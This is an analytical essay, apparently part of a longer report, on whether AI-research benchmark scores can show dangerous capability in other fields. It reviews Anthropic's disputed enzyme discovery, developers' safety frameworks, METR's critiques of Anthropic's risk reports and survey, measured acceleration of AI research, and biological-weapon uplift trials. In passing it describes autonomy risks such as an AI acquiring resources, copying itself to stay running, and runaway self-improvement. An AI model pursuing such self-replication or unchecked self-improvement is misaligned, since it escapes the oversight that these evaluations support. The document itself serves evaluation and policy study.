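In September 2026 Anthropic claimed a more open-ended result. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a set of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The set resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic said Claude found the genes "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

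Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme and filed a report. Human scientists then analysed the finding and tested it in the laboratory. Anthropic has stated that people do all the physical work there, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

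Nobody has yet determined what the system does, and the research has not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary. Most of the remaining work is slow laboratory experiments, which the agents cannot do.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says the finding is essentially the same as his own unpublished one. His team had studied these enzymes for four years, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had shared its research with Claude. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. He told CNN that the model might have learned about it in training, but he thinks it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists gave the search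 more prior knowledge and direction than the announcement suggests.

If Claude had learned about the system from Mestre's drafts, it would have been recalling a discovery. If experts had steered it, they would deserve part of the credit for knowing where to look. Either explanation would weaken the case that Claude showed independent research ability. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

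Two groups can also make the same discovery independently. If so, the agents noticed in a day something that specialists also found worth years of study. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real change in Claude receiving a broad instruction and having to judge for itself what was interesting. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing the full prompts and logs and the results of a search of Claude's training data for Mestre's material. Until then, the case supports only the narrower claim that agents can search a large dataset and find a pattern that experts consider worth testing.

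### Whether staff and robots can fill the gaps

Defenders of machine learning benchmarks can argue that a model doesn't need hands, because people or automated laboratories can do the physical work. On this view, the model lacks only the opportunity to do that work, and the benchmarks still measure the abilities that matter. OpenAI's two studies support this argument for well-defined problems, since GPT-5 improved two working procedures without a body or any direct experience of a laboratory.

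The reply is weaker for tacit knowledge, because skilled staff bring their own when they carry out a model's instructions. They notice when an ingredient has come out of solution or cells look unhealthy, and they often correct the problem without being asked. The result then reflects both their knowledge and the model's. In Hong and colleagues' trial, some of the novices had GPT-5 for the last two weeks, and most of them could not assemble DNA even by a standard method. OpenAI's scientists, however, used the same model's suggestions to improve such a method. The tasks were different and the novices had other models for most of the trial, but the contrast suggests how much experienced staff can matter. A study could measure their contribution by asking staff to follow a model's instructions literally and record each point where they would have done something else.

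Robots have less tacit knowledge than people do. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio had a robot carry out one of GPT-5's improved procedures, which improved on the standard method 2.13-fold when the robot did the work and 2.39-fold when people did. The robot's results therefore showed which procedure was better, but it produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the human scientists. OpenAI suspects this was partly because the robot could not reproduce the details of careful manual handling. At Ginkgo, staff wrote all of the robots' programs in advance, and GPT-5 could only choose ingredients and amounts within limits that staff had set. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the awkward, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively.

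Robots are therefore a reasonable substitute in a repetitive search with one measurable goal, but a poor one when each experiment is new. In computational research, machine learning benchmarks are also most informative for searches of this kind. Better robots would widen the range of experiments a model can direct, but would not make it better at recognising a faulty measurement.

How much it matters that benchmarks leave out laboratory skills and materials also depends on who is using the model. A government laboratory or a drug company already has trained staff, equipment, materials and permits, so the quality of the model's ideas may be the main limit on its progress. Evidence of research ability, including a machine learning score if it transfers to other fields, then helps show what the model could add. A lack of technique and supplies is more likely to hold back a beginner working alone,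 so an uplift trial is the better guide. Developers' weapons thresholds have to cover both kinds of user.

Physical barriers can also disappear without any change in the model. Ginkgo's laboratory takes instructions through software, so users of a similar service can run experiments without owning equipment. If an evaluator judged a model safe because it could not do laboratory work, that judgement would hold only for users without a laboratory, and it would need revision once they could rent one.

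## Using AI research results to judge dangerous research ability

AI developers publish safety policies that name the abilities they consider dangerous and the precautions each requires. In these policies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use machine learning research scores mainly as evidence of a model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic also uses AI research ability as a proxy when it judges whether its models could automate research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development.

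### Separate tests at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "model autonomy". A model could score highly on autonomy by acquiring resources, by copying itself and staying in operation, or by improving itself through AI research. Chan and colleagues released MLE-bench in 2024 and offered it as a measure of this category. A medal in one of its Kaggle competitions is fairly direct evidence of machine learning skill, but it is little evidence of whether a model could rent servers and keep paying for them.

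In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the category with a narrower one, "AI self-improvement", which it tracks alongside biological and chemical ability and cybersecurity. It moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of topics for further research. A model reaches the "High" level of self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. OpenAI now uses machine learning benchmarks to judge self-improvement, which closely resembles what they test, and uses other tests for biology and cybersecurity.

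Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets separate thresholds for machine learning research, weapons and cyberattacks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, likewise covers chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and autonomy as separate domains. AISI places simplified AI research tasks under autonomy and uses them to study whether AI could dramatically speed up its own development, not as a substitute for biology tests.

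### Anthropic's early proxy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) sets an automated research threshold for AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or the balance of power. The examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now Anthropic evaluates systems only on AI research.

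The company gives three reasons for using AI research as its measure. AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems, it is easier to assess than other fields, and faster AI progress could by itself make every other threat develop quickly. Only the first is a reason to expect AI systems to automate AI research before other fields. The second explains why a developer would like to use this measure, and the third is a reason to watch AI research whether or not it predicts anything about robotics.

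Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* applied this approach to Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The report concluded that the model was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key domains. It described AI research as the domain Anthropic understands best and uses as its "early proxy". On this basis, it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

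The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests and staff opinion show that the model cannot automate AI research.
2. AI systems will be able to automate AI research before they can automate research in other dangerous fields.
3. Therefore the model cannot automate research in those fields.

If models can automate AI research before they can automate weapons research, and tests have shown that this model can't automate AI research, then it can't automate weapons research either. But doubts about the two premises add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that the tests missed the ability and a 10% chance that the order is wrong. The argument then supports the conclusion with only 85% confidence. The chance that the model can automate weapons research could be far smaller than the remaining 15%, but other evidence has to show this before anyone can call the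 risk very low.

### Tests close to their limit

Anthropic presented five kinds of evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| Internal suite on improving machine learning code and training small models | At or near saturation on most tasks |
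| Internal suite on scaled-down versions of Anthropic's research projects | 0.613, above the rule-out line of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Reported as nobody believing that it met the threshold |
| Tracking the pace of improvement between models | Roughly steady for about a year, with low confidence |

On the second internal suite, a score below 0.6 is taken to show that a model is clearly not equal to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the suite can no longer provide reassurance that the model is below that level. The score doesn't show that the model has reached it, because a threshold for ruling out an ability can be far too low to confirm it. The first suite is nearly saturated, so it could provide little reassurance either.

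Both internal suites, like the public machine learning research benchmarks, give the agent a defined task. Anthropic believed that Opus 4.6 might be approaching entry-level researchers on well-scoped tasks with clear criteria for success. But its staff said that the model could not manage itself through a week of ambiguous work, did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities, lacked taste, and had trouble revising plans in the light of new information. Kirgis and colleagues found much the same gaps when they gave agents open research questions.

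Anthropic's case that the model could not automate AI research therefore depended mainly on people's opinions. In a note on its policy page that month, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently showing that a model had not reached its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic asked staff whether the model, given better scaffolding and tools, had a more than 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Asking about an entry-level researcher was cautious, because a model that can't replace one can't replace the whole research staff. A firm "no" would therefore leave a margin for error.

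METR reviewed the argument with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several reasons to doubt that the answers were a firm "no". The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which meant any probability below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write down their own percentage.

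Five of the 16 had initially chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of these exchanges. It worried that people might give more reassuring answers in conversation than in a survey, and that Anthropic had followed up only with those whose answers suggested higher risk. Anthropic also counted one of the five as a "no" even though that person never directly said that the model fell short. METR treated the miscount as a significant problem in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

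That leaves 15 clear answers, which is a small sample. Suppose they came from a random sample of technical staff, and let $q$ be the share of all staff who would have said that the model met the threshold. The largest $q$ that fits 15 negative answers at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-q)^{15} = 0.05$$

so $q$ could be as high as 18%. If the five original answers are a better guide than the later ones, the share could be higher still.

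The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Its title referred to ASL-4, the level of safeguards at stake, and its opening line described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that Anthropic did not expect to see within three months. METR considered this a minor problem and was more concerned that people may be poor judges of what AI adds to their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced software developers expected AI tools to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they thought the tools had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the trial shows how wrong such impressions can be. The Anthropic staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged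 from 30% to 700%.

METR's objection about partial automation would hold even if the survey were perfect. The survey asked about replacing a person, but Anthropic's threshold also covers dramatic acceleration. An AI system could accelerate AI progress enormously without fully replacing any researcher, if it wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of the research.

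METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. The absence of such reports is direct evidence about weapons or energy research, so it doesn't depend on which field AI automates first. However, this evidence arrives only after release, and a group working in secret would not publish a report. METR also noted that Anthropic could have blocked publication under the review's pilot arrangement. Anthropic made no redactions.

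### The August report and what followed

Anthropic published the next edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August 2026. It covered models up to 15 July and explained an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. According to a summary on the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic now rated the risk from automated research "low". The blog describes this as no change, but the February rating was "very low", so the rating rose by one step.

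Anthropic was also less sure of its rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer capture increases in ability. The machine learning tests that had been the most objective part of the February case no longer showed differences between new models.

A newer test, CoBench, partly replaced them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it measures how many technical problems a model can trace to their root cause, using problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could solve reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks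 that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. CoBench can therefore still help rule out full replacement of research staff, although the 85% threshold is a judgement, like the 0.6 threshold that Opus 4.6 passed.

The July policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or the pace of AI progress could double for reasons that plausibly include the automation of AI research. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

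The second route depends more on measured progress than on test scores, and it has been harder to rule out. METR examined it during an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The central result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Because the interval includes 2, it is unclear whether the pace has doubled. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI but notes that human researchers remain in control.

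Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured acceleration. Researchers may be overestimating the effect again, or much of the extra output may add little to progress.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as reading the evidence more firmly, as a sign that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible with a low risk rating because Anthropic treats doubling as a warning. The outcome it considers most relevant to its decisions is a runaway process with a total gain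 of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold in one year, compared with ninefold in the example above.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's conclusions harder to verify and promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

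By November, the model still could not fully replace AI researchers, but the claim that it could not dramatically accelerate their work was doubtful. If dramatic acceleration can't be ruled out in AI research, then AI research ability can't be used as a proxy to rule it out in energy or weapons research.

Timing also matters for an early warning. METR published its view of the July models 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. In those 16 weeks, Anthropic finished training two more internal models.

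### Whether AI research comes first

METR thought the order claim was "likely to be correct", but criticised Anthropic for not arguing for it. It asked for evidence from several sciences, such as comparisons between models and human experts, uplift trials, or the impressions of experts who had tried to automate their own work. Simple benchmark results might be enough for fields where models are very weak. METR did not examine the claim in depth because it lacks expertise in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity.

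AI research is digital and gives fast feedback, so there is good reason to expect it to be automated before other fields. Developers also have unusual advantages in automating their own field. They can turn records of their past projects into training tasks, and their staff use each new model every day and notice where it fails. Speeding up AI research is also worth a great deal to an AI company, while few of its employees could judge whether a model was good at designing batteries.

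Anthropic's August report added some of the comparisons METR had asked for. As thezvi recounts, one expert estimated that AI was speeding up robotics research by about 10%. In biotechnology, AI was not yet shortening the development cycle much, because of physical bottlenecks and because laboratories had not reorganised their work around it. It was mostly too early to see effects in energy, semiconductors, weapons development, neurotechnology and nanotechnology. Together with METR's estimate for AI research, these results fit the order claim. But the robotics figure is one person's impression, and METR criticised the staff survey on the grounds that people judge such effects badly.

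Specialised models are the most obvious exception. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind beat its general models on life science tasks, and a developer could train a similar model without making it any better at AI research. This is a bigger problem for a regulator who wants one test for every developer than for Anthropic's claim about its own models, because Anthropic knows which of them it has specialised. Deliberate limits on a model's AI research abilities, like those on Claude Fable 5, also distort the proxy. An evaluator can avoid this by testing Mythos 5, which rud.is describes as having the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with fewer filters.

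People can also supply whatever the model lacks. The order claim compares full automation in one field with full automation in another, but a weapons programme that already has laboratories and trained staff may need help with only one step. Anthropic's policy reflects this in its separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it can substitute for one of the perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Such a model could be far from running a research field on its own. METR's point about partial automation therefore also applies to other sciences, especially when a team is held back more by a lack of expertise than by a lack of time.

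Physical bottlenecks are a partial answer to this objection, because they limit how much good advice can speed up laboratory work. But a team that could never have finished without a specialist gains a great deal from a model that fills the gap, even if the work goes no faster.

Anthropic's decisions show partial ability in biology arriving before the ability to automate AI research. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, stronger protections that include filters against dangerous biological requests. Nine months later, it still judged that the more capable Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI research threshold. Had Anthropic assumed that a model below the AI research threshold was also safe in biology, it would have released Opus 4 without those filters. The biological threshold concerns helping people with basic technical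 training, while the AI research threshold concerns automating professional research. AI research may still be fully automated before biology, but partial help in biology is already dangerous.

AISI found a similar pattern. Models outperformed experts with doctorates on open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, while the best ones completed just over 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour. These results show that whether biology or software ability comes first depends on which biological ability an evaluator counts, but they don't prove that biology came first, because written questions and software tasks have no common scale of difficulty.

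Experts also disagree about how likely AI is to automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers expect full automation while others see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. If progress stalled just short of full automation, a model could keep failing the AI research test for years while specialists in other fields found more uses for it.

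Even if AI research ability does come first, the size of the gap matters. A five-year gap would give governments and laboratories time to prepare. But the gap might be short if, as Anthropic worries, automated AI research could make every other threat develop very quickly. An evaluator who relied on the proxy would then have little warning, because the other dangers would appear soon after it stopped ruling them out.

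### When a model does well at AI research

If models can automate AI research before research in other fields, a weak AI research result can help rule out dangerous ability elsewhere, but a strong result can't establish it. A model that can automate AI research may still be unable to do anything in weapons research. In Anthropic's evidence from 2026, the pace of its AI research rose sharply, while a robotics expert saw a gain of about 10%.

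A strong AI research score is still an indirect reason for concern about other fields. Faster AI research produces better general models sooner, and those models may be better at biology. Earlier test results also go out of date sooner. If AI progress has doubled its pace, a six-month-old biology result is as out of date as a year-old one would have been before. Developers should therefore test other fields more often after a strong AI research score.

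AI developers already test their models directly in some dangerous fields. Anthropic's February report has separate sections on automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that all developers test their models against each of four risk categories and publish a summary of the results. Most of this testing would be unnecessary if AI research scores were enough to judge ability in biology.

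In one of the direct tests, a controlled trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with internet access alone scored 25% on average, while people who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, raised scores by a factor of 1.70. Both results were below the factor of 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, and every plan contained critical errors. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 anyway because it could no longer rule out the danger given the evidence as a whole.

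The planning trial is a much closer measure of the feared outcome than a Kaggle medal, but it is also a proxy. Writing a plan is not laboratory work, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did no better than others at completing the core laboratory tasks. The results can also go out of date. Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Opus 4.6, so the February report used the figures for Opus 4.

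In February Anthropic rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from automated research "very low". These ratings cover different dangers, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that even Anthropic, which relied on the reassuring AI research result, did not treat it as settling the question of weapons. No one ran a comparable trial for energy or robotics, where the February case depended entirely on the proxy. An uplift trial would be easier in robotics than in biology, because the researchers could work openly and with few safety restrictions.
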